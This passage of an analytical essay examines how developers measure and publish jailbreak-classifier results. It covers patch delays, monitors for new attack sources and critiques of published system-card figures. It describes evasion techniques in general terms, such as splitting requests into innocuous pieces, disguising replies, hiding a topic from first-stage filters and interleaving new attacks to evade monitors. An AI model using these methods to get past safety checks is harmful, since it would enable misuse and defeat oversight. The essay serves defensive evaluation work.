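Suppose attackers first use a technique on 1 March, the developer confirms it on 19 March, and the developer releases an updated classifier on 20 March. The developer could advertise a response time of one day, although attackers could use the technique for 19 days. Where privacy rules allow, the developer can run the updated classifier on stored conversations to look for earlier uses, which may show that the technique was first used before 1 March.

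The report should also list the families that the developer hasn't fixed and how many days each has gone unfixed, because an average over completed updates would leave them out. Sangfor's system fixed 14 of 15 new threats in about two months. Two rounds of updates didn't fix the other, an attack in a language with little training data, and it went to the security team.

How much a delay matters depends on the harm. Peng and colleagues note that patching works better when an attacker needs a long series of exchanges than when a single answer can cause serious harm. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) builds the delay into the decision to keep a model available. Its hypothetical developer needs up to a month to respond to a new threat, so the risk forecast for a month ahead must stay below the limit. The month is an arbitrary placeholder.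 A developer that has recorded its delays can replace it with a cautious estimate based on them, counting each delay from the attack's first use.

### Detecting attacks from an unknown source

To shorten the time before discovery, a developer can monitor attacks for signs of a new technique. Qian and colleagues do this with their p-values for each known source (one attack method used against one model). Their monitor that looks only at recent prompts works in three steps:

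1. For each new prompt, calculate a p-value against every known source.
2. For each source, average −ln p over the last ten prompts. Call this the evidence against that source.
3. Raise an alarm if the lowest evidence against any source stays at or above a threshold for three prompts in a row.

If a known source produced the prompts, the evidence against it averages about 1. The main experiment used a threshold of 2.556, which corresponds to a typical p of about 0.08. Suppose there are two known sources, and the evidence is 0.9 against one and 5 against the other. The first source explains the prompts well, so the monitor raises no alarm. If the values are 3.1 and 5, both exceed the threshold, and the monitor raises an alarm once this has lasted for three prompts.

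A switch between two known sources can cause a false alarm, because for a while neither source accounts for all ten prompts. After 12 prompts from the new source, the old source no longer affects the decision.

This monitor had a detection rate of 45.8%, and the one that accumulates evidence over the whole stream had a rate of 64.8%. Both were tested on eleven attack methods and four models, with one method at a time treated as unknown. The streams used to measure detection each had 1,000 prompts and changed source halfway through. Neither monitor raised a false alarm in 1,835 streams from a single known source.

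The cumulative method detects more because it adds up weak evidence, but it can also add up chance results. In a separate check with fixed thresholds, it raised false alarms in none of the 40-prompt streams but in 14.8% of the 1,000-prompt streams. The ten-prompt monitor raised false alarms in 1.0% of the longer streams.

Qian and colleagues then added each monitor to two existing guardrails, MTK and Prompt Guard 2, which had stopped 39.7% and 30.4% of otherwise successful attacks. After an alarm, the system sent every later prompt for stricter review. Adding a monitor raised that share by 7.0 to 10.0 percentage points. The system stopped five to eight more of these attacks for every 100 additional prompts sent to review.

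These gains depend on several assumptions:

- The review always prevents a harmful answer.
- Every prompt in the stream is an attack.
- The attacks come from one source at a time.
- Attackers don't react. The experiment replayed recorded prompts, so they couldn't.

The second assumption is the hardest to meet in a product. Harmless prompts would probably also look unlike every known attack, so ordinary traffic could set off the alarm. Qian and colleagues didn't measure the effect on harmless users. Running the monitor only on prompts that the classifier flags would exclude the attacks the classifier misses. Monitoring accounts already under suspicion may be more practical.

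An attacker could also hide a new technique among old ones. When streams alternated between known and unknown sources every three prompts, the monitor raised an alarm in only 8% of the unknown segments, compared with 45% when they alternated every 12 prompts. It still caught at least one unknown segment in 61% of the streams that alternated every three prompts. A long period without an alarm is therefore weak evidence that no new family has appeared, though an alarm is a good reason to investigate.

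### Versioned reports

Each report should carry a version number that identifies the classifier, its threshold, the main model and the set of attacks. The developer can then decide in advance which changes require a new test:

| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| New classifier weights, instructions or threshold | Every family and the false positive rate |
| New main model | The share of attempts that get a harmful answer; also every family and the false positive rate if the classifier reads the model's internal state |
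| A new family appears | That family on the current version, then every family after the update |
| The false positive rate on recent traffic leaves its reported interval | Every family, after resetting the threshold on recent harmless traffic |
| Three months without any of these | Fresh attacks in every family, written against the current version |

Three months is an arbitrary limit, and a product with higher risks may need a shorter one. Some triggers come from outside the company, such as the discovery of new ways to circumvent safeguards, which AISI lists among the external developments relevant to its model evaluations. The hypothetical developer that Clymer and colleagues describe keeps its red team working after release, partly to find such methods before attackers use them widely.

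When a new attack family appears, the developer should test the current classifier on it before changing anything. This test is the only chance to measure how this version handles the family without preparation, because the family becomes known as soon as the developer uses its attacks, or synthetic copies of them, for training or tuning.

Suppose the developer in the invented test trains version 2 on multi-turn attacks. Before release, a new family appears that uses mathematical notation, and the developer tests both versions on it:

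| Miss rate | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-turn | 70% (held out) | 8% (known) |
| Split request | 45% (held out) | 43% (held out) |
| Mathematical notation | 66% (novel) | 64% (novel) |

The classifier improved greatly on the family it trained on but barely changed on the two it didn't train on. Without the last row, the worst-family miss rate would fall from 70% to 43%, and a reader might wrongly conclude that the classifier had become much better at handling new attacks.

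The developer should therefore move the 70% to the archive with the rest of version 1's results, since it was measured before the classifier had any multi-turn training. The 45% for split requests is also out of date because it comes from version 1, although the family is still held out. The developer should check the new figure of 43% too, since some of the multi-turn training examples may also split a request into pieces. If they do, split requests are no longer a properly held-out family, and the developer has to either remove those examples and retrain or find another family for the test.

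## Judging the safeguard results that developers publish

Customers and regulators rarely get a table of miss rates by attack family. They usually get a launch announcement, a research paper or a system card, the document of test results that a developer releases with a model. Seven questions help to work out what such a document establishes:

1. Which attack families did the test include, and does each have its own result?
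2. Which families were absent from the classifier's training and tuning data?
3. What was the threshold, and what share of harmless inputs did the classifier flag at that threshold?
4. How many attempts did each family get, and how many of them were really different?
5. Do the figures describe the classifier or the whole system?
6. Who ran the test, and could they change their attacks after a block?
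7. What did the developer withhold?

### Constitutional Classifiers and their successor

Anthropic trains its Constitutional Classifiers on synthetic examples generated from a "constitution", a set of written rules about what the model may help with. The best-known result for the first generation, from 2025, is a fall in jailbreak success from 86% to 4.4%, measured for the whole system. Anthropic derived a 95% block rate from this result, but that rate covers only attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. In a bug bounty, which paid outsiders to break the system, participants found one universal jailbreak.

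For the second generation, Cunningham and colleagues had people attack four systems in turn. They counted a "high-risk vulnerability" when one attack got answers to at least six of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Each answer had to contain at least half the detail a model without safeguards would give.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Of these, answered all eight | Production queries refused |
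|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading both sides | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% |

The final version had the lowest rate, about one vulnerability per 198,000 attempts, compared with one per 53,000 for the last generation. This difference is weak evidence because testers found only one vulnerability in the final version. If both systems were equally vulnerable per attempt, the final version would still have shown one or none about 15% of the time. The testers made about 114 attempts an hour over an estimated 1,736 hours, so many attempts were probably near-copies or automated.

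For the last two systems, Anthropic also replaced four of the eight test questions, showed testers sample questions with the scoring criteria, and changed the rewards. Better-informed testers would make the newer systems look worse than they are, while harder questions would make them look better.

Anthropic says that nobody has found a universal jailbreak for the final version. This is correct only in the stricter sense that no attack worked on all eight target questions. The paper's definition requires success on only a majority of them, and the one high-risk vulnerability worked on at least six, so it seems to count as a universal jailbreak.

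Anthropic describes the 0.05% refusal rate as a rate on harmless queries, but in the paper it is the share of all production queries that the system would have refused, including any real attacks. It is therefore closer to an upper limit on false positives. Anthropic also calls it an 87% drop from the 0.38% published for the original system in 2025. Compared with the 0.073% in the table, the drop is about a third, and both intermediate systems refused less than the final one. These rates come from different periods and different main models, so small differences may not mean much.

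The paper is less informative about attack families. Cunningham and colleagues name two that got past the previous generation of classifiers, split requests and disguised replies, but give no separate rate for either, before or after the redesign. The paper shows that the new design roughly halved the rate of vulnerabilities, but not whether it blocks those two kinds of attack.

The developers also tested some classifiers on a fixed collection of about 7,000 exchanges, all from testers whose work had never been used in training. This is a sensible precaution against memorised prompts, but two people can use the same technique, so the training data probably already included these attack families. When the developers combined two classifiers, they chose the weighting that did best on the test set. Equal weights did nearly as well for the pair they adopted, so this probably made little difference.

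### Five months of Fable announcements

Anthropic's launch post of 9 June 2026, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, reports that the safeguards trigger in under 5% of sessions on average. (Mythos 5 is the same model as Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted, for vetted users.) This figure includes sessions with real attacks, harmless requests, and requests in the safety margin, which Anthropic blocks on purpose, so it isn't a false positive rate either. It also isn't comparable with the 0.05% figure, because it is measured per session rather than per query.

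A hacker called Pliny the Liberator claimed to have got useful information on cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives out of Fable 5 by prompting it through several AI agents. An Anthropic spokesperson told SecurityWeek that this was not a jailbreak of the safety systems, because a real one would have to get past the core safeguards and provide meaningful help. Whether an attempt like Pliny's counts as a miss depends on how success is defined, so the definition has to appear next to the figures.

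Amazon researchers reported a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. After learning of the report, the US government put export controls on both models on 12 June, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced the end of the controls on 30 June, along with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases.

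Publishing a result for a single technique is unusual, but Anthropic had already trained the new classifier to block this one. The post doesn't give the number of attempts or the block rate before the fix. It acknowledges that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging but doesn't say how many more, which makes the 99% hard to judge.

Later announcements were mostly about blocking fewer requests. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported in August that Anthropic had cut biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology. Anthropic published *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) on 9 November. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reported that Fable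 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests and that Anthropic considers its safeguards as strong as the previous model's.

Both changes may be improvements, but a fall in blocks can't establish that. Suppose an old version blocks 1,000 requests, of which 900 are harmless and 100 are attacks, and the new version blocks 450 of the same requests:

| | Harmless requests blocked | Attacks blocked | Total |
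|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| New version, if nothing is lost | 350 | 100 | 450 |
| New version, if half the attacks now get through | 400 | 50 | 450 |

A developer could truthfully advertise 55% fewer blocks for either new version. To support the claim that a new version is "as strong as before", the developer needs the miss rate for each attack family on both the old and new versions. The June launch figures are for a classifier that Anthropic has since changed at least twice, so a buyer should check the date of any figure before relying on it.

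### Rating single jailbreaks

The suspension of Fable 5 prompted Anthropic to draft a scale for the severity of cybersecurity jailbreaks, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). It adds up scores on four axes:

- capability gain, or how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools;
- breadth, or how many distinct offensive tasks it works on;
- ease of weaponization, or how little effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack;
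- discoverability, or how easily an attacker can obtain the technique.

If the capability gain is zero, the rating is CJS-0. Otherwise, the total sets the minimum rating, which the assessors may raise but not lower.

Severity ratings show how harmful each miss was, whereas a table of results by attack family counts a miss the same whether the reply was a novel attack tool or something any search engine would find. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that makes a model find Log4Shell, a software flaw. The jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021, when nothing else could find the flaw. Today every scanner detects it, so the same jailbreak scores zero. Severity ratings therefore go out of date too, sometimes because other tools improved rather than the classifier.

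However, the scale rates jailbreaks that somebody has already found, and doesn't measure how often a classifier fails. A developer that barely looked for jailbreaks could honestly report that it knows of none above CJS-1.

### The Fable 5.1 system card

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, contains several kinds of safeguard result that are easy to confuse.

The first is coverage, the share of harmful cybersecurity exchanges that the classifiers flag. Fable 5.1 "fully saturates" this test, so the test can no longer show an improvement. The result pools all categories of harm, such as malware and data theft, which describe the subject of an exchange rather than the jailbreak technique.

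Another test uses real requests that ask a model to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic sampled these requests from traffic that its monitoring probes had flagged and had a language model grade them. Requests that the probes missed probably never entered the sample. The classifiers' first stage is also a probe, so it could miss the same requests, in which case the test would underestimate the miss rate.

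To measure false positives, Anthropic sampled cybersecurity traffic from two earlier models and kept the sessions that a language model classified as purely defensive. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these sessions than Fable 5 did, but more than two other recent Claude models did. The block rate on these sessions is a better measure for security engineers than an average over all users, most of whom never ask about cybersecurity.

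The card also reports a test of robustness against an attacker that adapts. A language model without safeguards plays a hacker with a concrete goal, such as encrypting a victim's files, and may call Fable 5.1 up to 400 times. The attacker learns when the classifier blocks it and can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. An automatic check confirms whether it reached the goal. Anthropic concludes that Fable 5.1 is about as robust as Fable 5. Anthropic had changed the tasks and grading since its previous report, so it reran the older models, which makes the comparison much more trustworthy.

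The tasks are again grouped by goal, such as ransomware or data theft, rather than by technique. Anthropic also trained the classifiers partly on attacks from its own automated red teamers. It doesn't explain in the card how different those red teamers were from the attacker in the test, so readers can't tell which of the attacker's techniques were new to the classifiers.

Three outside firms tested the safeguards as well:

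| Tester | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Labs | About 74 hours, over 6,500 requests | No universal jailbreak; 11 candidate breaks on four tasks |
| 10a Labs | Over 6,700 prompts | No output that an attacker could weaponize |
| Gray Swan, knowledge questions | 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions, automated attacker | Useful answers to two dual-use questions |
| Gray Swan, vulnerable code | 24 scenarios, automated attacker | Found vulnerabilities, which the policy permits; no working exploit |

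Gray Swan's result of zero successes on 100 harmful questions is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 3% for that attacker on similar questions.

The Trajectory Labs result is the most useful because Anthropic describes how the breaks worked. In ten of the 11 breaks, the testers split an attack into pieces that each looked defensive or educational, and never showed Fable 5.1 the target or the overall aim. Six of those ten sessions produced no working exploit. The other four did, with a weaker model supplying the critical steps.

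Anthropic doesn't count these as failures, since its policy permits each individual request, and it expects that weaker models could do about as well without Fable 5.1. That may be right, but someone would need to test it by giving the weaker model the same four tasks alone. A table of results by attack family would need a separate row for split requests, with a note on whether a permitted piece of a prohibited task counts as a miss, because counting all ten sessions as classifier successes would hide the only technique that made any progress.

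On most interfaces, a request that the classifiers flag goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of getting a refusal. This affects how to read the card, because an attack can still succeed after a block. A figure for the whole system has to include anything harmful that Opus 4.8 provides.

The card's general safety results were measured without the classifiers. Fable 5.1 gave a harmless response to 94.67% of harmful requests through the programming interface and 99.53% in Anthropic's app. The difference comes from written instructions that the app gives the model. A reader could easily mistake either number for the classifiers' block rate.

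### Figures for other developers' models

Readers cannot answer any of the seven questions from the figure that OpenAI published for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity blocked than before. That increase could come from a classifier that went from catching 5% of attacks to 50%, or from one that blocked ten times as much because its threshold was lower.

According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI has used a two-stage system in which the first stage checks only whether a conversation is about a sensitive topic, such as biology, and sends any that are to a stronger classifier. An attack that hides its topic never reaches the second stage. For any two-stage system, the developer's table should therefore give each attack family's miss rate at the first stage as well as its final miss rate.

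Kramár and colleagues' work on probes for Google's Gemini comes closer to reporting results by attack family, because it gives separate miss rates for existing jailbreaks, multi-turn attacks and attacks rewritten as stories. For xAI's Grok 4.5, FAR.AI's leaderboard gives third-party results by harm domain. These results cover the whole system, so readers can't use them to tell whether a weakness lies in a classifier or in the main model.

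### Red-teaming and family tables

A search for universal jailbreaks can find weaknesses that don't show up in a table of results for single techniques. Anthropic's previous-generation system had one classifier for the prompt and another for the reply. Attackers got past the first by scattering the request through a longer text, and past the second by having the model disguise its answer. If a tester had tried each technique alone, one of the classifiers might have caught it.

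Red-teamers also check the quality of the answers that an attack obtains. Cunningham and colleagues measured how much two attacks weakened the main model, using a multiple-choice science exam on which guessing scores about 25%. Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, 49% under one attack and 32.3% under the other. A family with a high miss rate may therefore be less dangerous than that rate suggests if its attacks leave the model barely able to answer. A table could list the drop in exam score in an extra column, though a better-designed attack from the same family might cause a smaller drop.

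The failures that red-teaming results omit are mostly the narrower ones. An attack that gets full answers to five of the eight questions isn't counted as a high-risk vulnerability, although one of those answers might be all an attacker needs. Anthropic also raised the rewards for universal jailbreaks and lowered them for attacks that got fewer answers, so testers had less reason to pursue a technique that worked only sometimes. The number of hours testers spent without success also doesn't show which attack families they tried.

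The result also depends on who takes part. Nobody in the bounty programme found an attack that got the two-stage system to answer all eight questions, but experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and substantial effort. Cunningham and colleagues disclose this in a footnote, which is some of the best evidence in the paper about how far to trust the count of zero for the final version.

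A developer could get more from both methods by labelling each red-team result with its attack family. The four systems had 21 high-risk vulnerabilities in total, and Anthropic required later participants to document how they developed their attacks. By counting how many of the 21 used each technique, the developer could see which rows of the table need more attempts and which combinations need their own rows.

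### What evaluators and regulators ask for

The UK's AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps for a developer:

1. State what the safeguards have to achieve, against which attackers and under what assumptions.
2. List the safeguards, including those that keep the others effective over time.
3. Gather evidence that they work, from red-teaming, fixed datasets and automated attacks, with third parties collecting or assessing some of it.
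4. Plan regular reassessments.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and write down why.

The institute also released a template of questions for developers to fill in, which *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* describes as lightweight. Its summary of the steps includes no request for results by attack family, but a table of them would fit easily into the third step.

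The first step is to state in advance what miss rate would be unacceptable, and published results lack this step most often. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that readers of Anthropic's biology tests can't tell what score would have crossed the company's next risk threshold. Safeguard results have the same problem. Without a stated limit, a developer can call a 5% miss rate a success and then say the same of 15% a year later.

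AISI's example safety case, written with Clymer and others, goes further by connecting the test results to a decision. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In AISI's summary of the example, a hypothetical developer measures how much effort an attacker needs to get past the safeguards, testing the components separately where it can't test them all at once. The developer then feeds the result into an "uplift model", which estimates how many people would give up at that level of effort and how much harm the rest could do.

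Averaging across attack families can badly distort such a model. Suppose five families take an attacker 40 hours each to exploit and a sixth takes two. The average is about 34 hours, which might deter most people, but an attacker who knows about the sixth family needs only two. The model should therefore use the easiest family for attackers at each level of resources, which a developer can't identify from pooled results.

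No public rule seems to require results by attack family yet. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 card lists the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act among the rules its compliance framework addresses, but the card doesn't break results down by technique. Regulators may get more detail in private. CAISI, the AI testing centre at the US standards agency NIST, examined Fable 5's safeguards before and after the June fix. Anthropic reports CAISI's opinion that they are "extraordinarily strong" but gives no figures from CAISI's tests. MLCommons has a public taxonomy of attacks, but its benchmark results don't show how each model did on each category. The biometric standard requires testers to report an error rate for every species, but no equivalent standard is in force for jailbreaks.

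### Does a public table help attackers?

Publishing miss rates by attack family would show attackers where to start, which is a serious reason for developers not to do it. Suppose a classifier blocks eleven families well and one badly, and an attacker needs ten hours to try each family. An attacker who tries them in random order would find the weak one after 65 hours on average, while one who has the published rates would need only ten.

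Anthropic's severity scale gives a technique the full score for discoverability if it is already public and zero if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, so publication alone can raise a jailbreak's rating.

Hiding which attack family a classifier handles worst protects a well-defended model more than a weak one. It protects very little if outsiders can find a universal jailbreak for a few hundred dollars, as FAR.AI did with some models. Testers took an average of 27 hours to find each attack that got answers to all eight questions past Anthropic's previous-generation classifiers, and 100 hours to find the one that did so against the successor. With defenses like these, a good hint could save an attacker days.

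An attacker learns almost nothing from the family name "multi-turn attacks", because everyone in the field already tries them, but learns nearly everything from the name of one obscure cipher. The objection that publishing results by family helps attackers is therefore much stronger against a finely divided table than a coarse one, but unfortunately coarse families can hide failures.

Developers have four ways to publish more without giving the weak family away.

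A developer can replace the names of attack families with codes, so that the table lists families A to F with the number of attempts, the miss rate, and whether each family was known or held out. Readers can check the sample sizes and the worst result, and they can follow family F between versions if the codes stay the same. They can't tell whether F matters for their own product or compare it with another company's family F. Attackers may also guess a name from the other columns, so the developer might have to leave out the skill level. Somebody independent should hold the key to the codes, or the developer could merge two families between versions without readers knowing.

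Developers can give full tables only to evaluators and regulators, who can use the details to demand a fix. Anthropic has promised to notify the US government of significant jailbreaks and to share new safeguards for independent testing. It also publishes a redacted version of its *Risk Report* (2026), with a section on the scope of the redactions, so it already has a process for producing two versions of a document. The drawback is that everyone else has to rely on the evaluator's verdict. A verdict such as "extraordinarily strong" would be far more useful with the number of attack families tested and the worst miss rate beside it.

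A developer could publish results for an attack family only after fixing the weakness, as software companies usually do with flaws. Anthropic endorses the view that responsible disclosure of software flaws helps defenders more than attackers, but its redeployment post also notes that jailbreaks are harder to find and patch. Some may have no fix for a long time, which could let a developer keep its worst family secret indefinitely. A deadline would help, for instance one that requires publication after 90 days unless an outside evaluator agrees to an extension. The developer should also publish the miss rate from before the fix, because a later figure like "over 99% blocked" shows only how well the patch worked.

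The developer in the invented test could publish "70% missed in the worst of six families" without naming that family or describing it further. Attackers would learn that a weakness exists, which most would have assumed anyway. Customers would learn that the 95.4% average doesn't protect them from someone who finds the weakness, but they wouldn't learn enough to work around it, for example by switching off long conversations.

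Developers could include the first and last of these in every system card now with little risk to security, and add the names after a fix or at the deadline. Commercial risk may be the greater obstacle. Anthropic's newest models were unavailable for over two weeks after one report about a jailbreak technique, although Anthropic's own tests found that the technique gave attackers nothing they couldn't get from weaker models. A company that saw this happen will hesitate to publish a miss rate of 70%. Putting a severity rating next to each miss rate would reduce that risk, because a regulator could then distinguish an attack family that gets a model to do routine debugging from one that gets it to produce new attack tools.

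The hardest case is an attack family that is easy to use, gives attackers serious help and has no fix expected soon. Publishing its name would be reckless, but keeping it private won't protect anyone for long if other people can find it. The evaluator who holds the full table of results then has to press the developer to restrict the product, such as by limiting the feature the attack depends on or offering the model only to vetted customers.
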